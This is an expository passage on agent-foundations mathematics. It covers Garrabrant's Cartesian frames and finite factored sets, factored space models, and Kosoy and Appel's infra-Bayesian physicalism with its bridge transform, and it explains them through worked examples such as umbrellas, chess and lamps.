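Putting the two players back together is harder than taking the team apart. Garrabrant's tensor product $\otimes$ gives the combined agent every pair of an Alice option and a Bob option. Its environment contains every way of filling in the rest of the world that fits both players' frames. Formally, these are the morphisms from Alice's frame to the transpose of Bob's. Working through the conditions leaves two of them:

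$$\text{Alice} \otimes \text{Bob} \simeq \begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{nobody else presses} & \text{somebody else presses} \\ \hline \text{at least one presses} & 1 & 1 \\ \text{neither presses} & 0 & 1 \end{array}$$

The second column represents a possible third player, whom Shah calls Charlie. Alice's frame is the same with or without Charlie, because it records only that someone else might press the button. Garrabrant therefore defines sub-tensors, which keep only some columns of the tensor product, provided that each player's frame can still be recovered from the remaining columns. The two-player team is one sub-tensor of Alice's and Bob's frames, and the pair facing Charlie is another. If the worlds recorded which players pressed the button, Alice's and Bob's frames would be enough to determine the team's frame.

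Commitments and teams together account for all subagents. The decomposition theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that $C$ is a subagent of $D$ exactly when it is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of $D$. In this decomposition, $D$ first commits to the options that occur in the game $Z$, and $C$ is then one player's side of that game.

### Four ways to move the line

Garrabrant has four operations that turn one frame into another. Shah illustrates them with Alice's decision about dinner. Alice can cook and pick a recipe, or eat out and pick a restaurant. Suppose there are two recipes, soup and pie, and two restaurants, one Thai and one Greek. If nothing else matters, her frame has four rows and one column.

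Committing deletes the rows for the options an agent gives up. If Alice commits to eating out, she becomes an additive subagent who chooses between the Thai and the Greek restaurant. If she commits to cooking, she becomes one who chooses between soup and pie. The sum operation recombines these two subagents into the original Alice, who first decides which of them will act and then acts as that one.

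Externalizing hands part of the choice to the environment. If Alice externalizes the decision to cook or eat out, she still has to be ready for both:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{cook} & \text{eat out} \\ \hline (\text{soup}, \text{Thai}) & \text{soup} & \text{Thai} \\ (\text{soup}, \text{Greek}) & \text{soup} & \text{Greek} \\ (\text{pie}, \text{Thai}) & \text{pie} & \text{Thai} \\ (\text{pie}, \text{Greek}) & \text{pie} & \text{Greek} \end{array}$$

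This agent carries out whichever plan it receives. The opposite split gives a planner that chooses between cooking and eating out, while the environment determines the details. The planner and the executor are both multiplicative subagents, so they form a team within one person.

Assuming deletes columns. If one assumes that the executor's environment picks "eat out", the choice of recipe stops mattering and two pairs of rows become duplicates. The remaining frame is the one Alice would have if she had committed to eating out. In the umbrella story, $C_3$ becomes $C_2$ if one assumes that no meteor strikes, and the agent regains everything it controls in $C_2$.

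Internalizing moves a property from the environment to the agent. If the executor internalizes the choice between cooking and eating out, the result is equivalent to the original Alice. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce internalizing as the inverse of externalizing, but Shah points out that the two do not always undo each other.

For example, the agent in $C_1$ has no control over the weather, so externalizing the weather leaves the frame unchanged. But internalizing the weather adds rain and sun to the agent's choices, which produces the all-powerful agent that picks both the umbrella and the weather.

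The operations also fail to cancel in the other order, but in a different way. Internalizing the weather in $C_1$ gives the all-powerful agent again. If that agent then externalizes the weather, it has one choice to make for rain and another for sun. These choices can be combined in four ways, which gives $C_2$. The two operations have given an agent that could not respond to the weather the ability to do so, because externalizing always lets the agent respond separately to each value the environment might choose.

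### Several definitions of observation

Leaving aside agents with no options, a property is observable exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it gives back an equivalent frame. This round trip returns $C_2$ when applied to $C_2$, where the agent already sees the weather, but it turns $C_1$ into a different frame. *Eight Definitions of Observability*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, includes this condition among several equivalent definitions.

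In another equivalent definition, we split the agent into one that assumes $S$ is true and one that assumes it is false, each keeping only the columns where its assumption is guaranteed to hold. We then combine them so that the environment decides which assumption is correct and the agent has an option for every pair of responses. The property $S$ is observable if this reproduces the original frame.

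In $C_1$, the agent that assumes rain chooses between $ur$ and $nr$, and the agent that assumes sun chooses between $us$ and $ns$. Combining them gives four rows instead of two, so rain is not observable. The all-powerful agent can't observe rain either. Its single column contains both rainy and sunny worlds, so either assumption removes it, and the recombined frame has no columns.

These definitions agree with the one about conditional policies, which is some evidence that Garrabrant has found a natural concept. They also share its odd results, such as that an agent with only one option "observes" everything.

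### Coarser worlds

Frames over different sets of worlds need a different kind of comparison. Given a function $p$ from $W$ to a smaller set $V$, replacing every entry $w$ with $p(w)$ turns a frame over $W$ into a coarser frame over $V$. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with someone who can ask for chocolate or not. The environment settles whether the fruit on offer is an orange ($o$) or an apple ($a$), and whether there is any chocolate ($c$). The coarser worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate:

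$$\begin{array}{c|cccc} & O & A & OC & AC \\ \hline \text{ask} & o & a & c & c \\ \text{don't ask} & o & a & o & a \end{array} \qquad \longrightarrow \qquad \begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{fruit only} & \text{fruit and chocolate} \\ \hline \text{ask} & 2 & 3 \\ \text{don't ask} & 2 & 2 \end{array}$$

After the change, the four columns form two pairs of duplicates. Collapsing the duplicates removes the difference between apples and oranges, which doesn't matter to a decision about enjoyment.

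An agent controls a property of the coarse worlds exactly when it controls the corresponding set of fine worlds, because $p(a \cdot e)$ lies in the coarse set if and only if $a \cdot e$ lies in the fine one. Observation, however, can depend on the level of description. An option that carries out a conditional policy in the fine frame still carries it out after some detail is removed, so coarsening never makes an observable property of the coarse worlds unobservable, though it can make an unobservable one observable.

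Suppose the agent in $C_2$ writes its policy for the day in a diary before it looks outside, and the worlds include the diary entry as well as the umbrella and the weather. There are now eight worlds, one for each pair of policy and weather. To follow the policy "if it rains, do what I would do under *always carry it*, and otherwise do what I would do under *never carry it*", the agent would need the diary to read "always" on rainy days and "never" on sunny ones. It can't do this because it writes before it looks, so it doesn't observe rain in this finer frame. If we leave the diary out of the worlds, we get $C_2$ back, and the agent does observe rain.

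Both answers are reasonable. The agent chooses its diary entry without knowing the weather and decides whether to take an umbrella once it knows, but a frame has to represent the whole day as one choice.

### Time in a game of chess

Frames don't represent time explicitly, but they can describe a process in time if the options are whole policies and the worlds are whole histories. In Shah's example, Alice plays white and Bob plays black in a game of chess. Alice sees Bob's first move before she makes her second, but his move is not observable in her frame. For it to be observable, she would have to be able to condition everything she does on it, including her first move, which she makes before his.

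Externalizing her first move removes the obstacle. The resulting frame describes an Alice who takes that move as given, decides everything after it, and can observe Bob's reply. Repeating the step for each move gives a sequence of frames, one for each stage of the game, in which the agent controls less and observes more as the game goes on. Each frame is a multiplicative subagent of the original Alice.

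In a small example, Alice plays 0 or 1, Bob replies with 0 or 1, and Alice plays 0 or 1 again. She starts with eight options, since she picks a first move and, for each possible reply, a second move. Bob has four policies for replying to her opening, each of which is a column of the matrix. The column in which he copies her contains worlds where he plays 0 and worlds where he plays 1, so by the lemma about mixed columns she cannot observe his reply. After she externalizes her first move, the collapsed matrix has four columns, one for each pair of opening and reply, and sixteen rows, one for each way of assigning second moves to those pairs. Alice now observes Bob's reply and also her own opening, which she no longer controls.

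In this account, the order of events comes from the order in which a theorist externalizes the moves. The theorist can also legitimately externalize the second move before the first, and the frame does not mark this order as wrong, although the pattern of what becomes observable provides a clue. Garrabrant regarded the treatment as a beginning. He suggested looking at all pairs of things where some subagent could choose one while observing the other, and he thought the outer limit of those pairs resembled time.

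### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, derives time from a different structure. It starts with a finite set $\Omega$ and the partitions of that set. A partition divides the set into parts that don't overlap, so it works like a question to which every element gives one answer. A factorization is a set of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that picking one part from each of them always leaves exactly one element in common. These partitions are the factors. The set $\{0, 1, 2, 3\}$ has four factorizations. If a slash separates the parts of a partition, so that $01/23$ puts 0 and 1 in one part and 2 and 3 in the other, they are:

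$$\begin{aligned} &0/1/2/3 \text{ alone} \\ &01/23 \text{ with } 02/13 \\ &01/23 \text{ with } 03/12 \\ &02/13 \text{ with } 03/12 \end{aligned}$$

The first consists of a single question, "which number is it?". The others each consist of two of these three yes-or-no questions: is the number small (0 or 1), is it even, and is it an inner number (1 or 2)? The answers to any two of them identify the number.

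The size of a set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, which has a single factor. By contrast, a set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't include the sequence of these counts, and added it in April 2021.

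The history of a partition $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose answers are enough to work out the answer to $X$. Two further definitions follow:

$$X \perp Y \;\text{ if }\; h(X) \cap h(Y) = \{\}, \qquad\qquad X \leq Y \;\text{ if }\; h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

In words, $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal if they share no factors that they depend on, and $X$ comes before $Y$ if $Y$ depends on every factor that $X$ depends on. In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant compares histories to past light cones in physics. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so if one event precedes another, its past light cone lies inside the other's.

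Order in time depends on the factorization, much as control depends on the frame. Suppose $\{0, 1, 2, 3\}$ is factored into small or large and even or odd. These two questions are orthogonal, and the inner-or-outer question depends on both, so it comes after each of them. If the factors are instead small or large and inner or outer, then even or odd comes last. With only one factor, no question comes strictly before another, except the trivial question, which has a single possible answer and comes before all the others.

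### Working out which variable came first

This would be of limited use if someone had to choose the factorization by hand. Garrabrant admires Pearl's method for inferring causes from statistics, but calls it "kind of cheating" because much of the result depends on the list of variables it is given. He counts every partition of the set of observably different worlds as a variable, and asks which factored sets could have produced the data.

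The simplest case has two bits and four worlds, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let $X$ be the first bit, $Y$ the second, and $V$ whether they match. Suppose that in the data $X$ and $V$ are independent, $V$ varies, and $X$ and $Y$ are dependent. Pearl's method would consider only $X$ and $Y$, and could not distinguish between $X$ causing $Y$, $Y$ causing $X$ and a common cause of both.

Garrabrant can go further and show that $X$ comes strictly before $Y$. Since $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal, their histories share no factor. $Y$ and $V$ together determine $X$, so every factor in $h(X)$ must be in $h(Y)$ or $h(V)$, and since none is in $h(V)$, all are in $h(Y)$. By the same argument, every factor in $h(V)$ is also in $h(Y)$, and there is at least one because $V$ varies. So $h(Y)$ contains all of $h(X)$ and at least one more factor, as strict precedence requires. The argument holds for every factored set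 that fits the data.

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem links data to structure. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if and only if they are conditionally independent given $Z$ in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. But real data come from only one distribution, and an independence in it can be accidental. For example, when two coins are fair, the result of the first is independent of whether the coins match. That independence disappears if the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, whereas the two coins stay independent of each other whatever their biases. Inferences about time therefore depend on the assumption that the independences in the data are not accidents of this kind.

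Garrabrant also did not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a given temporal order follows from a set of independences. The theory covers only finite sets, and for some infinite sets the smallest sufficient set of factors does not exist. He hopes that an infinite version could describe continuous time and perhaps physics.

### The agent as one variable among others

A Cartesian frame has the division into agent $A$ and environment $E$ built in, as Rohin Shah explains in his summary of factored sets. The main change for the boundary is that in a factored set, $A$ and $E$ become two features of a single set $\Omega$, and a separate function sends each element of $\Omega$ to a world. There may be many other features, and any of them could belong to a second agent, to part of the first, or to something no one would call an agent.

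Garrabrant uses this to define observation again. Let the partition $A$ represent an agent's options, let $W$ now stand for the partition of $\Omega$ by everything in the world that the agent cares about, and let $R$ be an event. $A$ observes $R$ if two conditions hold:

$$A \perp \{R, \text{not } R\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \perp W \text{ given not } R.$$

In words, the agent's choice doesn't affect whether $R$ happens, and if $R$ doesn't happen, the choice doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. Such an agent can safely act as if $R$ were true.

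The blind agent in $C_1$ fails the test for rain, because its choice still determines whether it carries an umbrella on a sunny day. To represent $C_2$, let $\Omega$ have three factors with two values each: the weather, what the agent does if it rains, and what it does if the sun shines. The part of the agent that decides what to do in the rain now observes rain, because that part affects nothing when the sun shines. Shah describes rain and a wet pavement in the same way. Factors must be independent, so rain and the wet pavement cannot both be factors. The factors are instead whether it rained, whether the pavement would get wet if it rained, and whether it would get wet if it didn't.

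Two thought experiments show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a predictor decides whether to fill a transparent box by forecasting what the agent would do if it saw the box full. The agent can see into the box, but by Garrabrant's definition it does not observe the contents, because they depend on its choice. In the second, counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. After tails it asks the agent for money, and after heads it pays the agent only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that has seen tails cannot safely act as if tails were the only case, because its choice also affects what it receives after heads.

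Factored sets also give a definite meaning to "what if I did otherwise?". If we change the value of one factor and keep the others fixed, exactly one element of $\Omega$ results. In a frame, whoever writes down the matrix has to supply this answer. But the factored-set answer depends on having the right factorization. Statistics may narrow the choice, though only after someone has decided which worlds count as observably different, and nothing in the theory identifies which partitions should be called agents.

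Most of this was still a proposal in 2021. Garrabrant calls the part of his paper on applications much more speculative than the rest and expects some of its ideas to fail. His slides for *Finite Factored Sets* list a successor to Cartesian frames as future work. Shah also notes that the theory had not yet been applied to embedded agency, an application that had helped motivate it.

### Factored space models

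Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, recast the theory for readers who work on causality. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) lists their paper as submitted to the *Journal of Causal Inference*. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a sample space that is a product of factors, treat each factor as an independent source of randomness, and define every other variable as a function of the factors. They rename orthogonality "structural independence" and the order of histories "structural time". Their version of the fundamental theorem generalises the main theorem about Pearl's causal graphs to variables that are functions of one another.

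This matters most when a description mixes levels of detail. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and a thermometer measures that temperature with some random error. Once the temperature is known, the energies add no information about the thermometer's reading, and the same is true of the temperature once the energies are known. The standard rule for finding independences in a causal graph would then imply that the reading is independent of both the temperature and the energies, which is false. So no causal graph can represent all three variables correctly. A factored space can, because structural independence does not permit that inference.

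Cartesian frames also allow coarse and fine descriptions of the same world, but each description has its own frame, and a map connects the two. A factored space holds the team and the player, or the gas and its particles, as variables on one set. Any ordinary causal graph can be converted into a factored space, and one variable is then an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it comes strictly earlier in structural time.

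It is disputed whether this order should be called time. The forum note *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* defends the name by arguing that a direction of time is whatever order the independences in the world's statistics pick out, and that factored spaces extend this idea from the variables in a graph to every variable. A commenter objects that independences alone are not enough, because a chain in which $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$ produces the same independences as the reversed chain. The author accepts this for chains but replies that other patterns do fix the direction of some arrows. The two-bit example is such a pattern, and it fixes the order of two variables that a graph of $X$ and $Y$ alone would leave undecided.

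## Physicalist hypotheses and the bridge transform

In Garrabrant's theories, a theorist specifies which part of a structure is the agent. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent finds its own program in a description of the universe, and Kosoy told Filan that the agent expects to observe whatever inputs the program receives there. The theory therefore needs a way to determine which programs are running from a description of physical states. Kosoy and Appel do this with the bridge transform, which they build using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief they developed earlier for agents too small to model their whole environment.

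### Beliefs without a single distribution

A Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over everything that might happen, and in general it can count on learning only if its prior gives weight to the true environment. Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. One of its hypotheses correctly describes the bits on even days, but none describes the odd days. Suppose the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, when two-thirds of them are zeros. According to Kosoy, this mistake can also keep the agent from reaching the right beliefs about the even days.

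An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the odd days unspecified. It is a set of distributions with no weights on its members (Knightian uncertainty), and the agent judges each option by its worst expected loss over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss cannot exceed that worst case. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee and make the agent Bayesian.

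The two kinds of agent can also choose differently. Suppose that carrying an umbrella means a loss of 3, getting wet means a loss of 10, and the chance of rain is somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent. An infra-Bayesian agent carries the umbrella, because leaving it at home has a worst expected loss of 4. An agent that averaged the range to 25 per cent would leave it at home, because its expected loss would be only 2.5.

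Physicalism needs a slightly more general object than a distribution. A contribution on a finite set $X$ is a function $\theta : X \to [0, \infty)$ with a total of at most 1, so it is like a probability distribution from which some of the probability may be missing. A belief is a non-empty set $\Theta$ of contributions, and the expected value of a loss function $f$ is the worst one in the set:

$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{x \in X} \theta(x) f(x)$$

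The set must be closed, convex and downward closed. Closed means that it contains its limit points, which guarantees that the maximum exists. Convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. Adding mixtures never changes the maximum, because a mixture's expected loss lies between those of its ingredients. Downward closed means that if $\theta$ is in the set, so is every contribution that is nowhere larger than $\theta$. Adding these doesn't change the maximum either, as long as losses are not negative. Kosoy and Appel call such a set a homogenous ultracontribution, shortened to "ultracontribution" in the rest of this section.

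The worst-case rule is also used outside physicalism. Aryal (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, applies it to agents that learn from rewards.

### What a physicalist hypothesis contains

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs, each of which returns a symbol from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. A computational universe assigns an output to every program, and the set of all computational universes is $\Gamma = \Sigma^R$. For two programs that return 0 or 1, the computational universes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, and mathematics alone determines which, but an agent that hasn't run the programs doesn't know which. A belief about $\Gamma$ can express this logical uncertainty, which has no obvious place in a Cartesian frame.

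*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which explains and extends the theory and credits all of its mathematics to Kosoy, gives examples of what the programs might compute, such as the product of 7 and 9, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and how an exact simulation of someone's brain would respond to a given set of sensations. A program that never halts also gets an output in every computational universe. This causes no problem, because nothing in the physical world could contradict that output.

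The other ingredient is a finite set $\Phi$ of physical states. A state can be a complete history, such as everything that happens on a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world in terms of atoms and another in terms of fields. A physicalist hypothesis is a pair $(\Phi, \Theta)$, where $\Theta$ is an ultracontribution on $\Gamma \times \Phi$ that includes at least one complete distribution. Such a hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like.

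The joint belief matters because physics and computation are connected. Someone who doesn't know what $17 \times 23$ is can still be sure that a working calculator will display 391 if the answer is 391, and 401 if the answer is 401. A hypothesis about a world with such a calculator pairs each possible answer with a different state of the display. The hypothesis doesn't refer to the agent's camera or actions, so it needs no bridge rule.

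### How the transform works

The bridge transform adds a third component to the hypothesis, a set $\alpha \subseteq \Gamma$. It contains the computational universes that someone could not tell apart even after examining the physical state in every detail. If every member of $\alpha$ assigns the same output to a program, the physical state fixes that output, and the program is realized. If the members disagree, nothing in the physical world depends on which of them is right.

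The true computational universe must itself be in $\alpha$, so the transform uses only the pairs in

$$\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma = \{(y, \alpha) \in \Gamma \times 2^\Gamma : y \in \alpha\},$$

where $2^\Gamma$ is the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$. Given a hypothesis $\Theta$, Kosoy and Appel define $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ as the set of all contributions $\theta$ on $\Gamma \times 2^\Gamma \times \Phi$ that satisfy two conditions:

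$$\begin{aligned} &\mathrm{supp}\,\theta \subseteq \mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi, \\ &\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\big(\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma \times \Phi} \cdot (s \times \mathrm{id})_* \theta\big) \in \Theta \quad \text{for every } s : \Gamma \to \Gamma. \end{aligned}$$

The first line requires $\theta$ to put probability only on triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$. The second sets a condition that must hold for every function $s$ from computational universes to computational universes. We replace $y$ with $s(y)$ in each triple, delete the probability on triples where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then drop $\alpha$ from the triples that remain. The resulting contribution on $\Gamma \times \Phi$ must belong to the original hypothesis.

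The idea is that if the physical state leaves the universes in $\alpha$ open, then swapping one of them for another should give a combination that the hypothesis also allows. A contribution that puts all its probability on one triple $(y, \alpha, x)$ satisfies the definition exactly when $y$ is in $\alpha$ and the hypothesis allows the pair $(y', x)$ for every $y'$ in $\alpha$.

Kosoy and Appel admit that this intuition did not lead them to the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to quantum physics, raises a doubt about the second condition. A computational universe is a list of outputs, one for each program, but the functions $s$ can scramble these lists in ways that have nothing to do with programs, so a better definition might restrict which functions are allowed.

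### One program

If there is a single program and it returns 0 or 1, then $\Gamma = \{0, 1\}$ and $\alpha$ can be $\{0\}$, $\{1\}$ or $\{0, 1\}$. The program is realized if $\alpha$ has one member and unrealized if $\alpha$ has two. The table applies the rule to three hypotheses, each of which allows every contribution on the listed pairs.

| Hypothesis | Allowed pairs (output, state) | Possible $\alpha$ |
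|---|---|---|
| The state copies the output | (0, 0), (1, 1) | {0} in state 0, {1} in state 1 |
| The state ignores an unknown output | (0, x), (1, x) | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} |
| The output is known to be 0 | (0, x) | {0} |

Suppose the physical state copies the program's output, and $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ in state 0. Replacing output 0 with output 1 gives the pair (1, 0), in which the program returns 1 but the state records 0. The hypothesis rules out this pair, so $\alpha$ must be a single point and the program is realized. If $\alpha = \{0\}$, the same replacement causes no problem, because output 1 falls outside $\alpha$ and the test deletes it.

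If there is only one physical state $x$, whatever the program outputs, replacing 0 with 1 turns one allowed pair into another. The set $\{0, 1\}$ therefore passes, so the program need not be realized. The sets with one member also pass, so the transform doesn't rule out that the program is realized.

In the last row, physics still doesn't depend on the program's output, but the agent is certain that the output is 0. Replacing 0 with 1 now gives (1, x), which the hypothesis excludes, so the only possible $\alpha$ is $\{0\}$. The program therefore counts as realized even though no computer is running it. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory could replace infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy replied that if you ask "is the universe running 2+2?" the answer is always yes. An agent can only meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program if it has Knightian uncertainty about the program's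 output.

If a hypothesis expresses uncertainty about a program's output only by assigning probabilities to it, the program still counts as running. Suppose that a hypothesis consists of one distribution $\mu$ on $\Gamma \times \Phi$, together with the smaller contributions that downward closure adds. Take a complete distribution $\theta$ in its bridge transform. Choosing the $s$ that changes nothing shows that $\theta$ must agree with $\mu$ once $\alpha$ is dropped. Now suppose that $\theta$ gives positive probability to a triple $(y, \alpha, x)$ where $\alpha$ also contains a different universe $y'$. Let $s$ replace $y$ with $y'$ and change nothing else. The pair $(y', x)$ then receives probability in addition to the $\mu(y', x)$ it already had, which exceeds what the hypothesis allows, so $\theta$ fails the test. Every complete distribution in the transform therefore gives probability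 only to triples where $\alpha$ has a single member, which means that every program counts as running.

This is what Kosoy means when she says that the transform "more or less" degenerates on Bayesian hypotheses. The one-program case shows why she qualifies the claim. If the agent gives each output a probability of one half and physics ignores the program, the transform still contains contributions in which the program is unrealized, but each has a total probability of at most one half, so none is a complete distribution. A physicalist who averages a set of distributions into a single one therefore loses the difference between a program that runs and one that doesn't, as well as the guarantee against bad outcomes.

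### Partial dependence

Most physical processes fall between copying an output and ignoring it. Kosoy and Appel prove an exact result for one program whose output is completely unknown. Let $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ be the distributions over physical states that go with outputs 0 and 1. Then the greatest probability that the bridge transform gives to the program's being unrealized is

$$1 - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\phi(0), \phi(1)), \qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\phi(0), \phi(1)) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{x \in \Phi} |\phi(0)(x) - \phi(1)(x)|.$$

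Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same state. Suppose a lamp is red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2 if the program returns 0, and red with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.7 if it returns 1. The distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$, so the program is unrealized with probability at most 0.5.

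The bound follows from the swapping test. Probability on $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ has to remain acceptable whichever output we assign to it, so for each colour it cannot exceed the smaller of the two chances. That allows at most 0.3 on red and 0.2 on green, for a total of 0.5. We can picture the lamp as following one of two procedures with equal chances. In one, it ignores the program and is red 60 per cent of the time. In the other, it copies the output, showing red for 0 and green for 1. Red then has a chance of $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$ if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1, which matches the lamp's frequencies exactly.

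Kosoy and Appel also prove a cruder bound for any number of programs: $\alpha$ never contains a computational universe that the hypothesis excludes in the physical state at hand. This is enough when the state copies the output, but it gives no information about the lamp. Either colour is possible with either output, so the bound does not rule out that the program is certainly unrealized.

With several programs, $\alpha$ can record more than which ones run. For two programs with binary outputs, $\alpha = \{00, 01\}$ means that the first is realized with output 0 and the second is not realized. But $\alpha = \{00, 11\}$ means that the physical state determines that the outputs match, but not what they are. Kosoy and Appel call this entanglement between computations. A program with many possible outputs can also be partially realized, if the state rules out some outputs and leaves others open.

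This is a very broad notion of running a program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that if $\alpha$ leaves the product of 7 and 9 open, then nobody has ever worked it out on a calculator or in their head, and nobody has ever arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine. Laying tiles on a floor can therefore count as running a multiplication. This breadth lets an agent look for itself without knowing in advance what kind of hardware it runs on.

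### Why the transform cannot show that a program is not running

In the table, under the hypothesis that physics ignores an unknown output, the program may be unrealized but doesn't have to be. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that if a triple $(y, \alpha, x)$ is possible, so is $(y, \alpha', x)$ for any smaller set $\alpha'$ that still contains $y$. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. This also restricts what a physicalist agent can value, through the monotonicity principle.

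They defend it by considering what happens when an agent looks more closely. Imagine a hypothesis that describes a laptop only by its position and whether its lid is open. Nothing in that description depends on the programs inside, so they need not be realized. A finer description that includes the contents of the memory may show that several of them are. If the transform had declared on the basis of the coarse description that they were not running, the finer one would contradict it. Kosoy and Appel want more detail to narrow down the possibilities without ever adding new ones, and they prove that it does:

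$$(\mathrm{id}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma} \times t)_* \mathrm{Br}(\Theta) \subseteq \mathrm{Br}\big((\mathrm{id}_\Gamma \times t)_* \Theta\big)$$

Here $t$ maps fine physical states to coarse ones. Applying the bridge transform before discarding the fine detail never leaves more possibilities than applying it afterwards. If the fine detail depends on the programs only through the coarse state, as random scratches on a display would, it does not affect which computations are realized.

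The same holds for a hypothesis that becomes more definite without changing its physical states. If $\Theta_1 \subseteq \Theta_2$, then $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1) \subseteq \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2)$. This property, called refinement, forces the transform to be one-sided, as the table shows. Learning that an ignored program outputs 0 moves the hypothesis from the second row to the third, where $\alpha$ must be $\{0\}$. Under refinement, learning cannot add a possibility, so the second row must already include $\{0\}$.

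Two other results show that the third component contains the right information. Dropping $\alpha$ from the transform gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform never changes what the agent believes about programs and physics. The transform is also idempotent, in the sense that if we discard the physical state, treat $\alpha$ as the physical state and apply the transform again, we learn nothing new about which computations run.

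That result makes it unclear why the theory needs $\Phi$ at all, and a reader asked Kosoy about this. She answered that the agent's prior should favour simple hypotheses, and that the appropriate simplicity is arguably that of physical laws, which are about physical states. She conceded that it might be possible to rewrite the theory without $\Phi$, though not without the bridge transform.

### Mixing hypotheses

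An agent with a prior over many hypotheses has to combine them, and the order matters. Suppose the physical state is a single bit. On one hypothesis the bit equals the program's output, and on another it is always the opposite. On either hypothesis, anyone who knew the rule could read the output from the state, so the program is realized.

Now mix the two hypotheses in equal parts before applying the transform. If the output is 0, the state is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second, so it is equally likely to be either. If the output is 1, the same is true. The state no longer carries any information about the output, and the transform allows $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ with probability 1. It is like a message in a code whose key has been lost. In general, mixing can wash information out but cannot create it:

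$$p\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_1) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_2) \subseteq \mathrm{Br}\big(p\,\Theta_1 + (1-p)\,\Theta_2\big)$$

If the hypotheses have separate sets of physical states, the two sides are equal, because the state then shows which rule applies. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent transform each hypothesis by itself, discard the physical states, and mix only the beliefs about computations that remain. If hypothesis $i$ has prior weight $\zeta(i)$, the result is

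$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\, \mathrm{pr}_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma}\, \mathrm{Br}(\Theta_i).$$

### Whether it is a fact that a program runs

The table's last row raises a difficulty for a theory meant to describe the universe from no one's point of view. Any fact about computations that is certain under a hypothesis counts as manifest in every physical state the hypothesis allows. But a hypothesis is something an agent believes, so if one agent knows the trillionth digit of pi and another doesn't, they can disagree about whether the universe computes it, even if they agree about every particle.

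Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this, but suggest that there may be a sense in which the matter is objective. Their reason is that an agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned a fact about a computation, its memory physically contains that fact. The digit really is manifest from then on. They add that a second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist must agree that if the first learns the digit, the digit is manifest. They leave a formal theorem about agreement between physicalist agents to future work.

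The reply works for worlds in which the first agent exists and has learned the digit. But that agent's hypothesis makes the digit manifest in every state it allows, including states in which nobody built the agent or its memory failed. In those states there is no physical record to point to, and the agent counts the program as realized only because it knows the answer. The two agents could disagree about those states without either being wrong about physics. This matters in practice to Kosoy and Appel because they want an AI system and its user to minimise the same loss, which depends on which computations are manifest.

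### A transform that can rule programs out

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a second, "conservative" version of the transform and renames the original "liberal". The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and keeps only the contributions that make the sets $\alpha$ as large as possible. It then adds what is needed to make the result an ultracontribution that still passes the swapping test. If physics does not depend on a program's unknown output, only $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ remains, so the conclusion is that the program is not running.

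The conservative transform loses refinement, because learning more can add a possibility instead of removing one. If the agent then learns that the output is 0, the transform gives $\alpha = \{0\}$, which was not a possibility before. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets. They called it a "cheap way" to avoid the monotonicity principle and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 work reports the loss of refinement in a footnote and lists the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, so it doesn't settle whether they were right.

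The conservative transform remains idempotent, and it fits a direct definition of what a belief about running programs should be. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution on pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ that passes the swapping test against itself. Such a hypothesis cannot assign certainty to $7 \times 9 = 63$ unless something computes $7 \times 9$. The conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, whereas the liberal one produces only those that allow the possibility that every program is running.

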